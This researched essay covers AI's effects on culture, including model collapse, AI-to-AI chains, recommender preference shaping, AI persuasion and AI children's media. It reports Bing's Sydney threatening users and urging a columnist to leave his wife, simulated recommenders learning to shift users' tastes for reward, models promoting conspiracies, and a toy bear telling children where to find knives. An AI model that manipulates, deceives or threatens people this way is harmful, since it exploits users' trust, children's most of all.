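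Image generators have a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Qadri and co-authors, who found that these systems failed to produce some cultural artefacts and fell back on clichés when depicting non-Western cultures. An outsider may find a clichéd picture more convincing than an accurate one, because it matches the cliché they already know.

Errors can also feed back into training. In 2025, Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all the articles in the Greenlandic Wikipedia, many of them with machine translation. Wikipedia is often one of the largest sources of online text in a small language, so a model trained on such articles learns their mistakes, and people then add its translations to Wikipedia. The site's administrator, Kenneth Wehr, eventually asked Wikipedia to close it, and the language committee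 agreed. The same thing happens in English, but there is enough good English text to dilute the mistakes.

The same technology can help when speakers control it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from hundreds of hours of recordings that speakers contributed, and it decides who may use the data. Software like this can transcribe archives of elders' speech that few people have time to type out. The recordings can improve general chatbots' Māori only if the broadcaster shares them, so a community may have to choose between controlling its data and being well represented in the models most people use.

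### Complement or substitute

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models what happens over generations when AI makes people's work better and more alike. In the model, complement users ask AI for suggestions and do most of the work themselves, while substitute users let AI produce most of the result.

In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short by a typical amount, the learning error, but their results vary, and in a large group somebody usually beats the teacher. That person becomes the next generation's teacher. The distribution that Zhong and colleagues use gives a simple rule for the best learner's most likely result:

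best learner = teacher − learning error + spread × ln(number of learners)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is 6.9 for 1,000 learners. AI reduces both the error and the spread. In one of their scenarios, using AI as a complement cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, and using it as a substitute cuts both by 50%. The table applies those cuts to an invented starting error of 4 and spread of 1.

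| | Learning error | Spread | Typical learner, compared with teacher | Best of 1,000 learners, compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | −4 | +2.9 |
| Complement | 3.2 | 0.95 | −3.2 | +3.4 |
| Substitute | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | +1.5 |

Each person does best by using AI as a substitute, but a group that uses it this way improves less than half as fast as a group that uses it as a complement. In the simulations, groups that used AI as a substitute led at first, but groups that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations.

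People in the model copy the AI habits of those currently doing well, so using AI as a substitute takes over when everybody mixes freely. Using it as a complement can win if people learn mostly within separate groups, because the groups that kept their variety eventually pull ahead and others imitate them. This requires roughly nine in ten contacts to be inside the group. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping organisations distinct and training several specialised models instead of a few general ones.

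The simulation's results depend on the assumed size of the cuts. Doshi and Hauser's experiment supports a reduction in variety, but one far smaller than half. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that AI might speed up each round of learning enough to offset the loss. A deeper limitation is that the model ranks everyone on a single scale of skill. That suits boat-building or Go better than ballads, where much of the value of variety comes from having different songs rather than finding the best one.

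The rule also implies that in a small community with only ten learners, the best learner falls short of the teacher in all three cases, by 1.7 without AI, 1.0 with complement use and 0.8 with substitute use. A craft or language with few learners mostly needs accurate copying, so recordings, transcripts and good software are useful. But the calculation assumes that AI copies the tradition accurately, which it often fails to do for small languages.

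### Print and schools did this too

Sceptics can reply that culture has faced pressure towards sameness before. Printing helped to standardise spelling and favoured the dialects of the cities where printers worked. French schools punished children for speaking Breton. Radio and television then brought national accents into homes where nobody had spoken that way. People still wrote different books, and a shared language let readers enjoy novels from other regions.

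*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that earlier tools mostly affected specific tasks, while language models act directly on language. This is weak as a general claim, because schools and printing also acted on language, and schools did so by force. Two narrower differences are more convincing. First, French schools pushed children towards French while schools across the border pushed them towards German, so Europe as a whole kept many standards. In contrast, American and Chinese models both produced Parikh's oaks and hammers. Second, television changed what people heard, while autocomplete suggests the next words of a sentence someone is still writing.

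A chatbot, however, will at least try to switch to Breton on request, which a French schoolteacher in 1900 would not have done. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied. But the alternative answers also have defaults. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, though 44% of the answers were durian.

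The comparison with print and schools also gives grounds for both reassurance and concern. Breton survived, but with far fewer speakers, and the people who lost it were seldom the ones who had decided that everybody should speak French.

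## Culture passed from AI to AI

AI systems now read, answer and rewrite one another's work. AI-to-AI cultural transmission happens when a model takes in something another model made and its own output changes as a result.

Culture passes from one AI system to another in three ways, through conversation, rewriting and training. In conversation, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) read one another's messages, and the effect lasts only while those messages stay in their memory. In a rewriting chain, one system might summarise a news report, another translate the summary and another shorten the translation for a phone screen. Neither conversation nor rewriting changes the models. In training, developers build a new model from data that includes text written by an earlier one, so that text can change the new model itself.

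### The telephone game

Since Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932, psychologists have studied memory and communication by passing stories along chains of people. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites a prediction from this research that if each learner sees only what the previous one produced, the content drifts towards what the learners already expected.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested six language models, starting from 20 texts written by people. A model received a text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The result then went to a fresh copy of the same model, and so on for 50 steps. They tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

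Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. Length depended on the model, with GPT-3.5's texts getting shorter on average and GPT-4o-mini's getting longer. An attractor is a form towards which content drifts when it is copied or rewritten many times, and Perez and colleagues located attractors by fitting a straight line from each text's starting value to its final one. Suppose the line for length is

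final length = 300 + 0.4 × starting length

A text of 1,000 characters would be 700 characters long after one chain, 580 after a second and 532 after a third, and would eventually settle at 500. A text of 100 characters would also grow towards 500, so the attractor is at 500. Each chain leaves 40% of the distance to the attractor, so its strength is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, where 0 means no pull and 1 means that every text reaches the attractor in a single chain.

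Looser instructions produced stronger attractors. "Continue" produced the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest, presumably because a model falls back on its defaults when the instruction leaves it room. The result of a single step was also a poor predictor of later results in the chain. On one task, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

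*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and chains of 100 steps. In one test, the starting text was a 195-word article about a city renovating its libraries, which contained 26 facts and details. On average 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt mostly vanished within a few steps. In another test, the starting text set out three views on data privacy, and on average fewer than one survived.

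Much of this loss is unsurprising, because the researchers told each model to share "the important parts" and the library article shrank to about 50 words. Summarising explains less of a third result. The researchers wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain. The versions' assertiveness scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale, but after 100 steps all scored about 4.4. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

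Rewriting doesn't always reduce variety. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times in a row. When the models always chose the most likely next fragment, the chains soon began repeating the same sentences. One model swapped "begin" for "start" and back again indefinitely. When the choice was partly random, the chains produced many more distinct sentences. Alternating between two models or two instructions also kept producing new sentences. This is compatible with the other results, because a chain can continue to produce new sentences while its tone and confidence stabilize.

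### Pictures and captions

In January 2026, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau published an experiment in which one system drew an image from a prompt, another wrote a caption for the image, the first drew a new image from the caption, and so on. *'Visual elevator music'* (Elgammal, 2026) describes a chain that began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell a fragile peace deal and ended with an empty formal room with red curtains. The loops settled on a few themes, such as moody cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, whatever the starting prompt and however much randomness the researchers allowed. No model was trained during the loops, so the sameness can't have come from training on AI output.

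The loops can settle very quickly. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that in a similar loop, successive images were alike from the second pass onwards in nearly every case.

Elgammal, a computer scientist who works on AI and creativity, concludes that cultural stagnation is already happening. His conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which had no audience, no artist and nobody to discard dull pictures. He concedes that captions written by people lose detail too. A chain of human painters and caption writers might also leave out the prime minister, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the blandness is specific to machines.

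### Agents that agree on a name

Agents in conversation can also settle on shared habits. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with the naming game, which researchers also use with people. In each interaction, the software paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose a "name" from the same ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five interactions and did not know they belonged to a group. With three of the four models, all 24 agents were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

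Some letters won more often than others, even in populations whose agents had no measurable preference at the start. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move but 56% by their third. The shift came from how agents responded to their own history. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q next chose M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M next chose Q only 45% of the time. If agents had treated the two letters alike, these figures would have been the same. Testing one agent on its own would therefore have missed the group's bias.

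Agents that always played the rival letter could overturn an established convention once they made up a large enough share of the group. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with around 25% in experiments with people.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may simply be reproducing what they have read about such experiments. When they described the game to a range of models, most recognised it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models believed they were facing a single partner. They add that sticking with a first match would hinder agreement across 24 agents,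 since different pairs start with different letters, and that an agent following a memorised script would have no reason to give way to a minority.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) attributes part of the effect to preferences the agents already shared. Conventions formed in 10 of 12 openly available models, largely because the agents already leaned towards the same names, as Parikh's models all leaned towards oak. When each agent saw the names in its own shuffled order, agents still reliably agreed in seven of eight models, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their letters from the start, yet when they offered the whole alphabet, every population settled on A. So the agents do influence one another, but some of their agreement exists before they interact.

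### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when developers train each model on the output of the one before. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) lists symptoms found in experiments, including blurry or unrealistic images, less varied language and stronger biases.

Rare items disappear first. Suppose a model learns from 100 soup recipes, 90 for common soups and one each for ten rare ones. It then writes 100 recipes, choosing soups at random in the same proportions. Each rare soup has a 37% chance (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times) of not appearing. If the next model learns only from the new recipes, a soup that dropped out can't return.

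| Generation | Rare soups left if AI recipes replace the old data | Rare soups left if they are added to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10 |

The left-hand figures are averages. In the right-hand column, the original 100 recipes stay in the pile, so no soup can disappear. Keeping the original data is the main reply to fears of collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in 2024 with several kinds of model, and found that performance got worse when synthetic data replaced the real data but not when it was added to it.

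Adding data is also closer to how the web works, since old pages mostly stay up. Models have kept improving as AI text has spread there. Researchers now generally think total collapse results from replacing the old data, though a slower loss of rare material remains possible. In the table, each rare soup keeps a 1% share on average. A real model that overproduces the common soups, as the tree-naming models overproduced oak, would shrink that share every generation, even if the original recipe stayed in the training data. The danger is greatest where there was little human text to begin with, as with the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

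### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers. Its instructions contained the codename Sydney, and in long conversations it used that name, sulked, argued and sometimes threatened people. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, but the transcripts had spread across the web, and later models could play Sydney on request. In 2024 Roose reported that Meta's Llama 3, which had no connection with Bing, had answered a question about him with a rant that ended by saying it hated him.

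Sydney could plausibly pass from one model to another, since models learn from the web and the transcripts are there. Some commentators say it spreads because models can easily reproduce it, much as a catchy tune spreads among people. But people did most of the selecting. Users and journalists published the most alarming conversations, and readers passed them on, while developers have tried to train such behaviour out of their products.

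Testing whether Sydney is especially easy for models to reproduce would mean comparing it with other characters that people have written about equally often, and counting how often each appears when nobody asks for it. Nobody seems to have done this. Models can play Sydney, but they can also play Hamlet, and few people would say that Hamlet spreads by itself. The original Sydney can't have learned its persona from Sydney transcripts, and that persona may owe a good deal to decades of fiction about lonely and rebellious machines.

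### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, publishing manifestos against humanity and apparently inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity.

People were responsible for much of this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the news site 404 Media found a flaw that let people post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much the agents did unprompted. Most of the agents run on software that wakes them at set intervals, but an owner can tell an agent to post at any time. To measure how regularly an agent posted, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between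 its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3.

Li scored agents by how irregularly they posted. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human involvement. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced clearly began with an autonomous agent. The timing test is rough, because an agent on a laptop that its owner keeps closing will also post irregularly, and an agent that posts regularly may be following detailed instructions. Activity after a 44-hour shutdown supports the test, because owners had to log their agents back in and irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours.

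*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days. More than 91% of agents that started threads never returned to them. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. Agents fetched a checklist from the site and followed it step by step. They ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an item on the checklist. The low return rate is therefore less revealing than it looks, because the agents kept no memory between sessions and were unlikely to return to a thread unless doing so was on the checklist.

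Other studies found more social behavior. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that activity on the site had many of the same statistical patterns as human communities. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and found that they adopted the norms of individual communities, objected when others broke them, and posted more after receiving many upvotes. These findings need not contradict those of Zerhoudi and colleagues, because a model trained on millions of Reddit threads can reproduce how a community talks, including its complaints about rule-breakers, without learning any of this from other agents.

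### Copied culture and machine culture

Brinkmann and colleagues start from a strict definition, under which machines would have a culture of their own only if agents acquired it from one another, not from their training or instructions. If an owner invented Crustafarianism as a joke and agents then adopted it from each other's posts, it would still count as part of their culture. But Li found that the distinctive features of a thread's opening post faded quickly as agents replied. At the measured rates, only 30 to 40% of that distinctiveness would remain after one level of replies, so little passed from agent to agent this way.

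One way to detect such learning is to run many identical populations separately, as the Music Lab did. If they all settle on the same convention, it probably came from the model, but if they settle on different ones, the agents' history with one another must have mattered. In the naming game, different letters won in different runs, but some won far more often than others, which suggests that both played a part.

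Better candidates come from experiments in which agents don't start with a human vocabulary for the task. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained populations of up to 1,000 simple agents to name things by communicating with one another. Even the largest group communicated successfully 96% of the time and mostly shared the same names. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), a random invented language became more regular as language models learned it and passed it down eight generations. In one resulting language, words for two objects end in "-pepi" and words for three end in "-pitite". No person designed those endings, though language models are trained on a great deal of text about grammar and may be biased toward languages with suffixes.

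Human culture also accumulates. Each generation improves on what it inherits, until people can build boats that nobody could have invented alone. These invented languages became tidier, but they only had to describe the same few shapes, colours and amounts.

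## Changing what people want, and the case of children

People inherit tastes from earlier generations, as well as technologies such as boats. Children who grow up eating chilli come to enjoy a burn that newcomers find unpleasant, and few people like their first coffee. Preference shaping means changing what people want rather than serving wants they already have. All culture does this, so it can't be wrong merely because software does it. An objection has to be about how the change happens or whom it serves.

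### Four tests

Three influences might change what one girl wants. She starts piano lessons at eight wanting to play film tunes, and ten years later she loves Bach. A shoe company pays athletes she admires to wear its trainers, and she comes to want a pair. A video app's data show that fans of prank videos nearly always watch the next clip, so the app gives her a few more pranks each week until she watches little else.

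One test is whether the influence involves deception. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction suits arguments better than tastes. The piano teacher probably tells small lies now and then ("you nearly had it"), while the shoe company can run its campaign without one false sentence and the app makes no statements. Unless hiding an aim counts as deception, the teacher is manipulative under this test but the app is not.

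Another test is whether the influence bypasses reflection. The trainers and the pranks fail, since both work best on somebody who isn't thinking about them. But Bach fails too, because the girl came to love the fugues by hearing them several hundred times, without any argument. A weaker but more useful test is whether the taste would survive her finding out how she got it. At eighteen she would probably laugh to learn that repetition gave her a love of Bach. She might mind learning that an app gave her a taste for pranks because prank fans are easy to predict. But she might not mind, and then this test gives no reason to object to the app.

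Whether she approves depends on when she is asked. At eight she would have said no to practising scales, so a rule requiring her approval beforehand would end piano lessons. Approval afterwards is too easy to obtain, because thorough shaping produces people who are glad of it, and the contented prank fan approves just as the pianist does.

The remaining difference is profit, but the teacher charges by the hour, so money alone can't be the problem. It matters more whether those influencing the girl gain from her tastes changing in a particular direction, regardless of whether the change is good for her. The teacher earns the same if her pupil ends up preferring jazz. The company gains only if the girl wants its shoes, and the app gains only if her tastes become more predictable. This test sorts the three cases as most people would, but it misses people who aren't seeking money, such as a father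 determined to raise a violinist. Such a gain is best treated as a reason for suspicion, and the next question is whether the girl would keep the taste after finding out how she had been influenced.

### Software that gains by changing its users

A recommender optimised only for the next click may change people's tastes by accident, but its training does little to encourage this. Some platforms also use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect the most reward over many steps. If changing a user raises later rewards, training can favour changing them, even if nobody at the company thought of it.

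Carroll, Foote and colleagues give a minimal example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so he scores the first one at −100. But watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0.

| Steps the software plans for | Total if it leaves Bob alone | Total if it shows conspiracy videos throughout |
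|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +100 |
| 10 | 0 | +800 |

Software that plans at least three steps ahead gets more reward by converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who can have one of two tastes. If the new taste yields a higher average reward than the old one ever could, software that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to create the new taste.

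Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured this in an earlier simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented users' tastes as points on a circle. The users started with similar tastes, but a recommender could get more engagement from users with certain other tastes, because they chose more consistently. The researchers then scored what users watched by their tastes at the time (engagement), by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had shown them random items.

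| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting tastes | Judged by tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender drove users into a small region of the circle. It got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, with videos that were worth nothing by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted one pushed users the same way, but less. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but the penalised recommender got about 30% less engagement than the far-sighted one without it, a drop that a platform would notice.

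The simulation shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. The researchers set up the simulated users so that manipulating them would benefit the recommender, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate what users want. The nearest evidence is the X experiment, in which seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed whom people followed.

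### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways to address this problem by specifying which of a person's preferences the software should serve, and find a flaw in each.

If the software serves whatever Bob wants at each moment, it converts him. Judging everything by what he wants at the end is worse, because the software then has reason to convert him even when it plans only one step ahead. Judging everything by what he wanted at the start protects him, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when he signed up, the software would work to keep him one. Sticking to what people wanted at the start can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet although it won't make him happy, and the software coaxes him into becoming one, which he hates.

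Other rules try to limit the software's influence. It could serve the tastes Bob would have developed without it, but then it could never help him improve on them, and the poet would still be unhappy. It could plan only one step ahead, but that encourages clickbait, which gets the next click but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Under a ban on all influence, the software would do nothing in most of the examples. Somebody could instead declare one set of preferences correct, which works if they choose well.

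The last option, Carroll and colleagues' own, allows influence only when every version of the person would prefer the result to having no software. It harms nobody by their own standards. But Bob's earlier and later selves disagree about everything, so the software may do nothing for him. The same rule would probably forbid the piano lessons, because the eight-year-old and the grown pianist disagree about scales.

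We can't settle this from the scores alone, because a good change can have the same scores as a bad one. If the videos were of opera instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated the first evening but enjoyed opera for the rest of his life, the table would be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues themselves note that a different story around the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. Telling the two cases apart requires information outside the scores, such as whether what Bob learned was true.

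### How far AI systems move people

Most experiments measure opinions, which are easier to survey than tastes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and people competed to change minds on British policy questions in text chats. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could research the topics in advance and win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with a professional canvasser raised donations by about 7 pence, and a chat with an AI raised them by 21 pence.

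The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. An AI held to human length and speed did no better than debaters with eight hours of coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's suspicion that their partner was making things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was false. This is a difficult case for Simon's distinction, because people received reasons they could in principle inspect, but faster than anyone could inspect them.

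AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. Telling them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, so the developer's choices matter a good deal.

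Two findings suggest that these effects would be much smaller in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

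The influence that fails the deception test therefore had almost no effect, while the influence that passes it had a large one. Part of the reason is presumably that economic policy seldom comes up when people ask for everyday help, such as recipes. Outside an experiment, people can also avoid open persuasion, and Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to very persuasive AI without any visible result.

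A 1-point shift could still matter if everyone shifted in the same direction. The experiment's chatbot opposed whatever each person already thought, so its effects on the population would largely have cancelled out. A default built into a popular assistant would push all its users in one direction for longer than eight weeks.

Writing assistants have larger covert effects. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* reports that Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and co-authors ran a similar experiment with 2,582 people and several public issues. *AI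 autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how that could happen. People who write with AI judge the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas, so even a suggestion they reject sets the subject. These experiments had everyone write about the issue and surveyed them straight afterwards, which probably explains much of the contrast with the eight-week study.

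Disclosing the influence doesn't reliably remove it. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning people about the biased autocomplete, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Results for chatbots are mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a notice disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade weakened its persuasive effect on all 60 policies tested, while a plain AI label did little. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), people who knew that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory still lowered their belief by about 9 points, and the effect collapsed only when the AI had to argue without facts. Their knowing the AI's aim counts in favour of that change of mind.

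### AI videos for small children

The tests depend on a person already having tastes and being able to reflect on them. A two-year-old has few settled tastes and can't yet reflect much, so there are few earlier preferences to consult, and the later ones will be partly the product of whatever the child watched. Parents judge on the child's behalf, but a father who hands over a phone while he cooks has approved only an app, and its ranking software picks the videos.

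Making a video for toddlers now takes little skill. A language model writes new words for a nursery rhyme, a music generator sings them, and a video generator animates them in short clips that the maker joins together. The maker can publish the result without checking the characters' anatomy. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, describes a version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" in which a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Landymore's *Shorts™ Circuit* reports that many of the videos pose as lessons, for example about the alphabet.

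The *Times* reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. After popular programmes such as *Bluey* and *CoComelon*, more than 40% of the recommended Shorts (YouTube's brief vertical videos) appeared to contain AI visuals, according to techyes' *YouTube's algorithm loves feeding AI slop to kids*. That share is uncertain because cheap children's animation looked strange long before AI. In 2017, YouTube removed many channels after the "Elsagate" scandal over disturbing cartoons with familiar characters. The main change since then is that such videos have become cheaper to make.

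Engagement is an especially poor proxy for what benefits young children. A toddler who stares at anything that moves can produce the same watch time as one who is learning her letters, and neither can fill in a survey.

Kapwing, the company that counted slop on TikTok, also looked at the 100 most popular YouTube channels in each country, 15,000 in all, and found that 278, or fewer than 2%, consisted entirely of AI slop. Daily Dot's *Make it stop* gives their total as 63 billion views and an estimated $117 million a year. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account, and 104 of the first 500 videos it received were slop. Headlines claimed from this that 20% of YouTube is slop, but the figure describes only what one new account saw. Neither count is specific to children.

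Bennett's *YouTube strikes down channels after investigation into "bizarre" AI content for kids* (2026) reports that YouTube banned a number of channels after the *Times* investigation. YouTube doesn't require makers to label animated AI videos for children, so parents have to spot them. In April 2026 the campaign group Fairplay sent YouTube and Google a letter from more than 200 organisations and experts, including the American Federation of Teachers. According to Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026), the signatories object to YouTube recommending the videos as well as to the videos themselves. Recommendation seems the right target, because labels can't help children who can't read, and banning channels one at a time is slow when a new one costs almost nothing to start.

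### What children learn from screens

Developmental research gives reasons for concern, though the classic experiments predate AI video. Children under about two and a half learn less from a recording than from a person doing the same thing in front of them. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and co-authors, American nine-month-olds who played with Mandarin speakers for twelve sessions learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart, while babies who saw the speakers on video did not. The response from another person seems to matter. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff reported in 2014 that toddlers learned new verbs over live video chat but not from recorded video.

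Impossible events in videos may also affect children. Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson found in 2011 that four-year-olds did worse on tests of self-control immediately after watching nine minutes of a fast, fantastical cartoon, and Lillard's later work suggested that the impossible events mattered more than the speed. These effects were short-term, and a ban on impossible events would also exclude most nursery books. The paediatrician Jenny Radesky, whose lab studies children's use of YouTube, also worries about AI videos so realistic that small children can't tell them from the real world. In an interview with Brookings (2026), she described much of the AI material as visually engaging but often meaningless.

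Yet children can learn from screens. When *Sesame Street* began in 1969, some American towns had much better reception than others for the channels that carried it. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found that children in towns with good reception were more likely to be in the school year expected for their age. The show's makers planned what children should learn and tested episodes on them, and makers of AI videos could do the same.

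### Stories and toys

AI could also give children books that no publisher would find worth printing. Since August 2025, Google's Gemini has been able to turn a parent's description into a ten-page illustrated storybook and read it aloud. A deaf boy could have a story about a pirate captain who signs, and a girl starting at a new school could have one about her own bus route. A parent can read the book first and throw it away if it is bad.

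Some evidence suggests that personalised and responsive stories help children learn. In a small study of 18 preschoolers in 2014, Natalia Kucirkova and co-authors found that children learned more new words from the personalised parts of a book. Ying Xu and co-authors reported in 2021 that children aged three to six who answered a smart speaker's questions during a story understood it about as well as children who talked with an adult. The children who talked with an adult said more and kept more to the point. The researchers had designed the speaker's dialogue around that one book, so the result may not apply to a toy that will talk about anything.

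Toys of that kind are already on sale. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had told its testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sex in long conversations. The maker, FoloToy, withdrew the bear and put it back on sale within weeks. Better filters can block such content. PIRG also found that some toys expressed dismay when a tester said it was time to go. This is harder to fix, because a maker may see a toy that a child can't bear to put down as a success.

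Bedtime stories often shape what children want. Parents use them to make children want to brush their teeth, without telling them that the story is meant to do this. The parent benefits if the child's teeth stay healthy and the child falls asleep during the story, whereas a company that sells a talking toy bear by monthly subscription benefits if the child stays awake and asks for another.

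## Personalised media, AI characters and shared culture

A girl whose father reads her *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* at bedtime can mention the caterpillar at nursery, and most of the other children will know what she means. If software writes her a new story every night, she may enjoy them just as much, but the other children won't know the characters.

The caterpillar book is a shared cultural text, meaning a work that many people know and know that others know. The second half of that definition comes from game theory, where a fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that weddings, inaugurations and rallies exist partly to create common knowledge. A couple could announce their marriage by letter, but at a wedding the guests also see one another watching. Chwe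 explained some advertising in the same way. Companies selling things people want only if others have them too, such as a new kind of computer, pay more per viewer to advertise during the most popular programmes. Apple advertised the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, when each viewer could assume that tens of millions of others were watching.

### Forty parents and a swimming pool

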